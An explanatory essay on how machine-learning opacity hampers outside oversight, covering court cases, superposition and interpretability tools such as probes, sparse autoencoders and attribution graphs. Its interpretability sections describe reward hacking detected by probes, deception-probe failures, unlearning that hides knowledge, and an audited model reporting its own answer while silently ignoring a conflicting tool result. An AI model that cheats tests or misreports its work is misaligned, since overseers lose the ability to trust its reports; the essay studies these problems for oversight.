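# Lack of Transparency in Machine Learning as an Obstacle to External Oversight

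## What outside overseers need to know, and what hides it from them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders, employers, courts and government agencies use such systems to score people or advise on decisions about them, and today's everyday chatbots are built with the same methods. A system is opaque when the people who need to judge it cannot see or understand how it works. Opacity is a particular obstacle to external oversight, which is the scrutiny of an AI system or its developer by people who neither work for the developer nor answer to it.

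Some of this opacity exists because companies keep their systems secret. But some would remain even if they published everything, because not even the developers can yet read a large trained model the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. Researchers, companies and legislators have tried remedies including tools for examining a model's interior, outside testing, published documentation and assessors who work inside the companies. How much each helps depends on what the overseer is trying to find out.

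### Who oversees, and what they ask

| Overseer | Typical question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Does the system comply with the law, and do its safeguards work? | Test results, internal records, a power to inspect |
| Court | Why did this decision come out as it did, and was it lawful? | The data about the person, and the effect of each item on the result |
| Auditor | Is the developer's claim true? | Documents and logs to set against the claim, and the means to repeat the tests |
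| Independent researcher | Does the system fail in ways nobody has reported? | Freedom to experiment and to publish |
| Insurer | How often will it cause a loss, and how large? | Records of past failures |
| Affected person | What counted against me, and can I contest it? | An intelligible reason, and someone with the power to change the decision |

Overseers can answer some of these questions without seeing inside the system. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) discusses COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica, without seeing the formula, compared COMPAS scores with what defendants went on to do. The scores were right in nearly two-thirds of cases, but among people who did not reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as whites to have been labelled "high risk". Critics accused ProPublica of oversimplifying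 and cherry-picking.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing his COMPAS risk score among the reasons. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the software had arrived at the score, because the company that made the software treated its algorithm as a trade secret. On appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the judge had not relied on anything withheld from Loomis, because the judge did not know how the score was produced either. The court upheld the sentence but required that judges in future cases receive a written warning about the software's secrecy and limited accuracy.

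Insurers are less familiar overseers. They can reward safeguards with lower premiums if they can price the risk, but may refuse cover if they can't. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. A few weeks later, Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed four policy interventions to help a robust AI insurance market develop in the United States. If insurers withdraw, oversight loses a group with a direct financial reason to learn how AI systems fail.

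### What there is to see

A model is the program that training produces. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a question, and computes an output, such as a score or a sentence. A very simple credit model multiplies each fact about an applicant by a number and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact expressed as a number, such as income or years at the same address. Each w is a weight that determines how much that fact counts. In training, the computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores past customers whose repayment record the lender knows, measures how far the scores are from the actual outcomes, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

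A neural network chains many such sums together. The results of each layer, after a small mathematical adjustment, become the inputs of the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with each applicant, while the weights stay the same. Anyone can see from the short formula above how much an extra year at an address counts, but in a network with billions of weights, usually nobody can say what a single weight means.

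Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which generate a chain of thought before answering. This is a passage of text that works through the problem. Overseers can read it if they obtain it, but developers may withhold it, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### One refusal, three sources of opacity

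A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had run an automated check and rated her as unable to pay. She tried to learn why, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which recounts its history in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case is a good test of the distinction the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew in 2016 between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill among the people examining a system, and a mismatch between the computation machine learning arrives at and the reasoning people can follow.

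The first obstacle for CK was secrecy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision, as the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data had been weighted equally, and it added nothing after the ruling. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

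The remedy for secrecy is a legal power to compel disclosure, which the CJEU strengthened in February 2025. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that people in most countries can already see which data a credit agency holds on them, but that the agencies have refused to reveal how they weight those data and consumers still have no right to obtain that information directly.

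Even if the company had sent CK its complete formula, she would have lacked the skill to understand it. The Vienna court enforcing the 2019 ruling also lacked the necessary skill. It concluded that only an expert could determine what the company should hand over, and it appointed one. The expert asked for the personal data that had gone into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. An expert can work with this information, but the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation for an ordinary applicant. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be more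 helpful. Addressing a lack of skill therefore requires both experts and people who can explain the experts' findings in plain terms.

The expert's list also assumes that the system has separate factors, each with a value someone can look up. If the company replaced its formula with a large neural network, a court could still order disclosure, but the company would hand over a file of weights that the expert could run but not read. CK's address would have no fixed value, because its effect would depend on everything else in her application. The expert could change the address and run the model again to see whether the outcome in her case changed, but would still not know why the network treats addresses as it does. Overcoming this problem takes research into how neural networks work, a simpler model, or a decision to leave the matter to a human being. A court order or a better-trained expert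 would not be enough.

Chesterman's division is close to Burrell's. He calls opacity proprietary when owners restrict knowledge of a system to protect an investment, complex when understanding the system takes specialist skills, and natural when the system relies on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and reaches its results in ways that people cannot follow. The two differ most over skill. Burrell thinks the audience lacks it, which suggests education as a remedy, while Chesterman thinks the systems are hard to understand because many people have added to them over the years, and his remedy is to call an expert witness. He regards proprietary and complex opacity as not particularly new for the law, which has long used court orders and expert evidence.

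That is too confident, given the two cases. CK won her order in 2019 but was still trying to have it enforced more than five years later, and Loomis never got one. Companies can also use secrecy for worse ends than protecting an investment. Chesterman himself cites Volkswagen, which wrote code to cheat regulators' emissions tests, and Uber, which built a version of its app that picked out users who seemed to be working for regulators.

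Secrecy also hides whether a system would be hard to understand even if it were disclosed. The COMPAS score for violent reoffending comes from an equation with a few weighted inputs: the defendant's education, current age, age at first arrest, and any history of violence or noncompliance. Car insurers estimate accident risk in much the same way. An expert who had the weights could have explained the score to Loomis in an afternoon. But a company has little reason to tell outsiders whether it is selling a simple formula like this one or a neural network that nobody understands.

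Whether natural opacity is tolerable depends on the decision. Regulators approve medicines whose mechanism is unclear if clinical trials show a benefit, and Chesterman accepts the same reasoning for AI when good results are what matters. He sets two limits. First, an opaque system may hide that its decisions rest on grounds the law forbids, such as race. Second, some decisions, above all those of courts, get their legitimacy from publicly stated reasons, so a criminal sentence given without explanation would be defective even if it were accurate.

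### Explanation is not disclosure

Transparency, interpretability and auditability are remedies for opacity that are easy to confuse. Transparency is the availability of accurate, usable information about a system, how it was made and how it is used. Interpretability is how far people can understand what happens inside a trained model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards set in advance. Auditability depends on things such as documentation, logs and traceable data.

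A developer can do well on one of transparency, interpretability and auditability and badly on another. If it publishes a network's weights but keeps no record of the training data, the model is fairly transparent, barely interpretable and hard to audit. A secret credit formula may be perfectly interpretable to the few who have access to it. The Vienna expert had auditability in mind when also asking for a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. An auditor's independence also matters. Companies rarely share the results of their internal audits, as Verma and colleagues note, and outsiders tend not to find such audits credible.

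Explanations are the easiest form of transparency for companies to offer, but Madalina Busuioc and co-authors argued, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that relying on them is a trap. They distinguish two meanings of transparency: disclosure, in which outsiders get the documents, data and model themselves, and communication, in which the holder keeps the information and describes it. Because seeing a neural network does not mean understanding it, many writers and policy-makers have concluded that disclosure is pointless and that explanation should replace it.

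Developers commonly produce such explanations by building a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first, then presenting the simpler model's reasons. The second model is an approximation, and may rely on entirely different facts about the applicant. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has observed that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would make the original unnecessary. Different techniques can also give different reasons for the same decision, and the company whose system is being explained usually chooses among them. Researchers have shown that an owner can tune an explanation model to hide bias from an auditor. Busuioc and co-authors conclude that once regulators accept explanations of this sort as transparency, nobody needs to examine the original model, and trade secrecy becomes stronger.

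A serious objection to raw disclosure is that it would overwhelm most people with material they cannot use. That is surely true of CK, and the CJEU agreed, but journalists, scientists and regulators could use the material on her behalf. Another objection is that disclosure might help tax cheats game the system that screens them. But gaming can be harmless, since someone who games a well-designed credit score by paying off debts has become a better credit risk.

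Giving the person an explanation is compatible with disclosure to somebody able to check it. CK's case suggests why such disclosure matters. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including her score, indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had found her unable to pay €10 a month. Without the formula and the data behind it, neither she nor the court could establish how both could be true.

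## Why a trained neural network is hard to read

An inspector who has all of a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input by carrying out the multiplications and additions in order. But an inspector usually wants to know something more general, such as whether a credit model ever gives people lower scores because of their ethnic origin. Nobody can run every possible input, so the inspector would have to work out from the weights how the model behaves on untested inputs.

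### Training writes no specification

Ordinary software starts with somebody's decision. A bank wants to refuse customers with unpaid debts, a programmer writes a rule to that effect, and an inspector can later find the rule, perhaps with a comment explaining it. The developer of a neural network also writes a program, but that program only makes the small, repeated adjustments to the weights that training consists of. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

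new w = old w − η · (∂E/∂w)

Here w is one weight, E is the error on the training data, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error would rise if w rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The rule doesn't include any reason why a weight should have a particular value, and the procedure doesn't record what the weight ends up doing.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." OpenAI describes its own work the same way in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), saying that it designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

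An inspector therefore has no plan to compare the weights with. The developer can supply the training data and the definition of the error, but neither describes the method the network learned. For example, a credit model may learn to use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnic origin because this reduces the error, even though nobody chose this and no document records it.

### Three features in two numbers

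A network would be easier to read if each neuron responded to a single feature. A neuron is the unit in a layer that produces one activation, and a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Some neurons in image networks do this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

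Elhage and colleagues studied one explanation, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer's dimensions are the separate numbers it can hold, here one per neuron. A case with three features and two neurons is small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a network has to pass on three facts about a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it quotes a price. The layer has only two neurons, so the network gives each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

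- French = (1, 0)
- dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
- price = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text by adding up the pairs of numbers for the features present. It reads a feature back by taking the inner product of the stored pair with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. The inner product of a direction with itself is 1, and the inner product of any two different directions is −0.5. For French and dog, for example, it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The network then replaces every negative readout with zero, an operation called a ReLU.

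| Features present | The two activations | Readouts for French, dog, price | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present, but when two are present, it understates both by half. When all three are present, their directions cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, that no method of reading the network could then distinguish the text from one with none of the features.

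The half-strength readings are a fault of the readout, because the activations still contain the information. Subtracting the lowest of the three readouts from each of them and dividing by 1.5 turns 0.5, 0.5, −1 into 1, 1, 0, which is correct. This works whenever at least one feature is absent. What an inspector finds therefore depends on the method used to read the activations, and a simple method can miss a feature that is present.

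Someone who can see the two neurons but has no list of features would find the first neuron at 1 for a French text and at −0.5 for a text with either a dog or a price. A value of 0.5 could come from French with a dog or French with a price. The second neuron is at 0.87 for a text with a dog, whether or not the text is French. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, and the dog feature uses both. French lies along the first neuron's axis only because the drawing started there. If all three directions were turned by 15 degrees, every feature would use both neurons.

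The connections are misleading too. Multiplying the storing weights by the reading weights gives one number for the link between each input feature and each output. The link from French to French is 1, and the link from French to dog is −0.5. The −0.5 is a by-product of fitting three directions into a plane, and the ReLU removes its effect whenever French is the only feature present, but an inspector might conclude from it that the network treats French as evidence against dogs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such connections as a central problem in moving from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the network more broadly. They also hinder the field's hope, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes as ambitious, of reading a neural network as people read a computer program.

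Training arrives at such arrangements because they reduce the error when features are rare. Suppose a network has a single number to represent two features, each present in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other. If it uses the number for one feature and ignores the other, its average error is p. If it stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, the readout fails only when both are present. This happens in a fraction p² of inputs, and the readout then gets both features wrong, so the average error is 2p². When p is 1 per cent, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Most texts don't mention dogs, quote prices or use French, so a language model has much to gain from sharing. Developers can limit the sharing by forcing most weights to zero, but this makes the model less capable, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

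### What later research confirmed and revised

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see when features would share dimensions. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

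Researchers have repeatedly found polysemantic neurons throughout language models, according to Barez and colleagues. Shi and colleagues describe a more quantitative check of the theory of superposition. In one version of the theory, a model's error should fall in proportion to 1 divided by the width of its layers, an exponent of 1. A fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91. This result supports the theory but doesn't show that superposition causes the pattern, because the researchers who made the fit looked for superposition only in the final stage of those models.

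Finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition, because they also appear in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random starting weights can place two features on the same neuron, and training may leave them there. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The triangles and pentagons that features form also depend on the set-up. Features that tend to occur together can form clusters or rings instead, and in real language models some quantities lie along curves, which a single direction cannot capture.

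Researchers also had to correct an early claim about computing with shared neurons, which is harder than storing information in them. Shi and colleagues recount a series of studies of a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 simple functions. The first team thought the network was computing more functions than it had neurons. A second team found that this apparent success came from an accidental mixing of inputs in the experiment and disappeared when they removed the mixing. A third team then changed the definition of the error to give large mistakes more weight. With that change, the network did share neurons. Each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions.

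An overseer can't rely on a label attached to a neuron, whether superposition or an accident of training mixed the features. Even a convincing label may mean little. One team collected the texts that most strongly activated particular neurons in a language model and looked for a common theme. Shi and colleagues report that random directions, which don't correspond to any neuron, produced coherent themes about as often. Researchers have tried to solve this by searching for the underlying directions with special tools, but those tools depend on assumptions about how networks store features.

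### The size of the computation

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A person reading one every second without a break would need about 5,500 years to read them all. The difficulty lies in how the weights combine, so reading them faster would not help much.

Modern language models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a running list of numbers. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds its result. After L layers, the list h is

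h = h₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L

where h₀ represents the input and each a is what one layer added. This looks like the credit formula, in which an expert can weigh each term separately. But every a depends on all the terms before it. Change one word of the input and any of the later terms may change, so an explanation that is right for one sentence can be wrong for the next.

A chatbot also repeats the whole calculation for each token (a word or part of a word), and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token. It remains hard to identify the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Researchers may also find a component that retrieves facts about Paris and confirm that it affects the answer, but their explanation may be incomplete because they still don't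 know whether other components in the network do the same job.

### Different weights, same test results

Very different models can pass the same tests, so good test results do not make it unnecessary to read the weights. Suppose a credit formula uses two facts, years at the current address and years with the current bank, and the two were equal for every past customer. A formula that gives 2 points per year at the address, one that gives 2 points per year with the bank, and one that gives 1 point for each will produce identical scores for all of these customers. Testing on more customers from the same records would not distinguish the formulas. But for an applicant who moved house a year ago and has used the same bank for ten years, the three formulas give scores of 2, 20 and 11.

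An inspector would see the difference at a glance in a formula this short, but an equally large difference in a neural network may be much harder to find. In one example, Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer than the rest. The best arrangement was a pentagon that stored all five features, until the rare feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Beyond that point, the best arrangement stored only the other four, as two opposite pairs. The two arrangements have the same error at the changeover. Training often settled in the worse arrangement, so the same data and the same program could lead to either. If the rare feature were a dangerous drug interaction, one network would register it and the other would miss it, with the same overall score.

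Conversely, files that look entirely different can contain the same model. Rotating the three directions in the French, dog and price example together by any angle changes nearly every stored number but leaves the inner products and every output the same. Comparing two files weight by weight therefore cannot show whether a company has deployed the model that an inspector approved or one that behaves differently.

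It is unclear how much an inspector's work on one model will help with the next. Barez and colleagues report that separately trained networks often develop similar patterns of computation. The evidence that these networks store information in the same form is weaker, and recent studies have found it fragile. Even a regulator who managed to understand one model completely might have to start again when the developer trained its successor.

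### Why auditing code or accounts is easier

Auditors cope with accounts and source code, which are also long and technical. A large company's books may contain millions of entries, but a payment of rent means the same thing wherever it appears, and it should match a lease and a bank statement. An auditor can check a sample of entries against such documents and draw conclusions about the rest. This doesn't work for a neural network's weights, because there is no document to check a weight against and its effect depends on the other weights around it.

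Code is a closer comparison, and it gives less reason for confidence in auditors. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1967 that programmers may only partly understand when the procedures in their own programs will call one another. Publishing the code does not guarantee that anyone will find its faults. A study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, found that half of the security flaws present from the start survived for at least 2.6 years.

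In conventional software, each line of code has a defined meaning, and somebody usually wrote it for a purpose. Volkswagen's emissions cheat depended on instructions for recognising a test, and an investigator with the code could search for them. If a neural network had learned to cheat in the same way during training, an investigator would have no such instructions to find, and possibly no engineer would have known about the cheat.

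### Do insiders understand the model any better?

In 2022 F. T. H. Lo argued for compulsory independent audits on the grounds that a neural network's weights are as obscure to the people who trained it as to outsiders. Lo contrasted this with traditional software, where programmers know what they have written and outsiders do not, so programmers can easily hide things in a large body of code. In machine learning most of the complexity is in the weights, so insiders would have no distinct advantage in understanding the model if auditors had equal access to the training process. A small team of auditors could examine the rest, which consists of the data, their preparation and a fairly short training program built largely from standard parts. Lo concluded that oversight should concentrate on that process, because looking for humanly understandable reasons inside the network is not worth the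 effort.

It is plausible that developers have no advantage over outsiders in reading a model's weights alone. Elhage and colleagues could say what each direction in their small networks meant because they had invented the data and knew the list of features. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, and a skilled outsider can search for features with the same methods as an insider.

But insiders search with better information. They know what went into the training data and how often, and which earlier versions failed and how. They may have copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They can also retrain it with one thing changed to see the effect, which takes far more computing power than most outsiders have. And they can ask the colleague who chose the definition of the error, which determined whether the work was spread across the 50 neurons. Most of Lo's argument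 therefore depends on the condition of equal access. To meet it, outsiders would need access to the records, computing power and staff as well as the weights.

Lo partly allows for this, acknowledging that insiders know more about how the company collected the data and set up the model, and that few companies would admit auditors unless the law required it. Lo is more optimistic about secrecy and expects companies to have trouble claiming that a training process with so little original code is a trade secret. But if data and their preparation are what distinguish one model from another, a company has the most reason to hide them.

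The advice not to examine the network's interior is harder to accept. An audit of the training process would not have distinguished the five-feature network that stored the rare feature from the one that dropped it, because both had the same data and training program. An overseer may also need to establish that a model cannot do something dangerous. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, which is why Barez and colleagues count proof of absence among the tasks that most need an analysis of the internal computation.

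## What interpretability tools can show an overseer

Interpretability tools turn part of a model's computation into something a person can read, such as a ranking of the input words, a score, a diagram or a sentence. These results are usually easy to get but hard to check, because nobody has a list of what the model computes. Researchers therefore test their tools indirectly. They may change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the tool's output implies, or try the tool on a model they have set up so that they already know the right answer.

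### Input attribution

Input attribution scores how much each part of a single input contributed to the model's output. In the simple credit formula, a fact's contribution is its weight times its value. In a neural network, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so there are several reasonable ways to divide the output among them.

Suppose a model refuses every applicant who has an unpaid debt or lives in a certain postcode, and both are true of one applicant. If a method measures each fact's contribution by removing one fact at a time, neither removal changes the refusal, so both facts score 0. If it starts with neither fact and adds one at a time, either is enough for a refusal, so both score 1. Shapley values, a popular method from game theory, average each fact's effect over every order of adding them, which gives each fact ½. All three calculations are correct, but an applicant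 who learned only that her postcode had scored 0 might pay off the debt, apply again and be refused again.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors published "sanity checks" for methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a network's answer depends. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned, some methods still highlighted almost the same parts of the image, so those highlights could not have shown what the network had learned. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors compared popular methods on several datasets, including the COMPAS records, and found that the methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the answers.

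Recent work on language models often tests attribution by deletion. Researchers delete the sentences that a method ranks highest, and if the ranking is good, the model's answer should deteriorate quickly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applied this test to a method that also traces the prompt's influence through the sentences the model writes before its answer. In all 40 tests on two mid-sized models, the method beat a simpler version that ignores those sentences, by 11 per cent on average. The tests only compare the two versions, so both could still be inaccurate.

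Deletion also has a weakness, because a model may be reacting to the oddness of a text with a gap in it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to meet two conditions. Its numbers must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the alterations must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. If a model never trained on texts with missing sentences, a deletion test fails the second condition, however well the numbers fit.

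### Probes

A probe answers one question about a model's internal state, such as whether a statement it is processing is true. The input is the list of activations h at one place in the network, and the output is a score:

score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + b

The probe uses the same formula as the credit example, with activations in place of facts about an applicant. Researchers collect the model's activations on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit v and b to separate the two groups. They then measure how often the probe is right on labelled examples left out of training. Running the probe takes so little computing power that a company can apply it to everything a model does.

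Probes seem able to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a post by Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and probes that detect it in real time.

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, which may not be what its name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing truth, lie and deception probes on a model playing characters whose statements contradict the facts, and identified role-play as a source of failure. The probes differed mainly in their training data. Developers presented some as deception detectors but had in effect trained them to detect lies. One probe, trained on bare factual statements, could struggle in a chat, so the researchers trained a second version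 on the same statements formatted as a conversation.

Even a good probe is hard to use when misconduct is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of cheating and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest work, and a model cheats in 100 out of a million tasks. The probe will flag 90 cases of cheating and about 10,000 honest tasks, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. An overseer told only that the probe is "90 per cent accurate" would not expect so many false alarms.

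A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction, a technique called steering, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could be used for both detection and steering without any training. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. In detecting harmful text, they generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

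Shone and Dunlap also examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. An outside tester would see that the treated models did worse on questions about it, but the models' internals showed that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of such a model's weights would want to know this, since somebody might find a way to bring the knowledge back.

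### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to list the features in a model's activations without labels, and in particular to undo superposition, the sharing of neurons between features. It is a small extra network. The first half takes the activations h and computes a long list of feature values f, none of them negative. The second half gives each feature a fixed direction, multiplies it by the feature's value and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

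loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every feature in use. The researchers choose λ, the weight of this penalty.

The example of French, dog and price from the previous section shows why both terms are needed. A text in French that mentions a dog has the activations (0.5, 0.87). Values of 1 for French, 1 for dog and 0 for price rebuild this pair exactly. So do 2, 2 and 1, or 5, 5 and 4, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The reconstruction error is zero in all three cases, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is 2λ for the correct answer, 5λ for the second and 14λ for the third, which gives the correct answer the lowest total.

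As a side effect, the penalty pulls feature values below their true level. For a text that is only in French, with λ set to 0.2, the loss is lowest when the French feature is 0.9 instead of 1. A heavier penalty gives a shorter list of features but a worse reconstruction. Neither term rewards a feature for matching a concept that the model uses. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce this match, but they have to check separately whether it does.

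Checking is a large job because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a real model can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses a language model to label each feature and then scores the labels.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model continues from a reconstruction of its activations instead of the real ones, its performance usually falls to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. An overseer cannot know whether the part missing from the reconstruction included the behaviour that matters.

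*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied a test similar to the 2018 one to SAEs. It used the usual measures to compare fully trained SAEs with versions in which the feature directions, or the pattern of which features switch on, stayed at random values.

| Measure | Random version | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
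| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE could therefore score well on all three without having found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from the comparison only that current measures cannot show that trained SAEs have learned anything, which leaves open the possibility that they have. This is a problem for auditors, because a company could present a high score in good faith and it would mean very little.

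*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that turning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was a mistake. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If this is correct, auditors could study neurons directly, with one less layer of approximation. They would still have to work out what billions of understandable parts do together.

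### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one output. To draw it, researchers first build a replacement model, in which part of each layer gives way to a transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that imitates what the layer does to its input instead of reproducing the input. The features that are active on the prompt become the nodes of the graph, along with the words of the prompt and the possible outputs. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out, the strength of the arrow from a feature s to a later node t is

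A = a · w

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of its link to t in the replacement model. A feature with an activation of 2 and a link of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the node it points to.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph while auditing Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which became active before the tool ran and outweighed the feature for the tool's result. So the model had worked out the answer in advance and reported its own result. An auditor with only the transcript would know that the report was misleading but not how the model arrived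 at it.

The graph describes the replacement model, and the real one may work differently. One simplification is that the method freezes attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one token to another, in the pattern it had on the prompt, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A graph can therefore show that information about the tool's result reached the answer, but not why attention moved it there. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* adds that the links between features are too noisy to read in general, so researchers have to draw a new graph for every prompt.

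When Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in 2025, they wrote that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate is useful in research because a scientist can pick another prompt, but it is poor for an investigator who has to explain a particular incident.

The best check is to switch off a feature in the original model and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, explains that this check is necessary because a graph can be a perfectly consistent account of the replacement model and still mispredict the original. A public benchmark also exists for tools that locate circuits, the small parts of a network that do a particular job. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 12 combinations of task and model, and that the largest model has 8 billion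 weights. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a tool works on the far larger systems that regulators worry about.

### Translating activations into text

The newest tools are language models that describe another model's activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about them. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), the user puts the activations in place of some of the words in a prompt and adds a question in plain English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of whatever the activations contain, without being asked a question.

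Nobody can compare such a description directly with the model's thoughts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a second network to work backwards. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both improve as the rebuilt version gets closer to the original. The team reports the quality as

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

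A text that carried no information would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial stage in which they learned to summarise text, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

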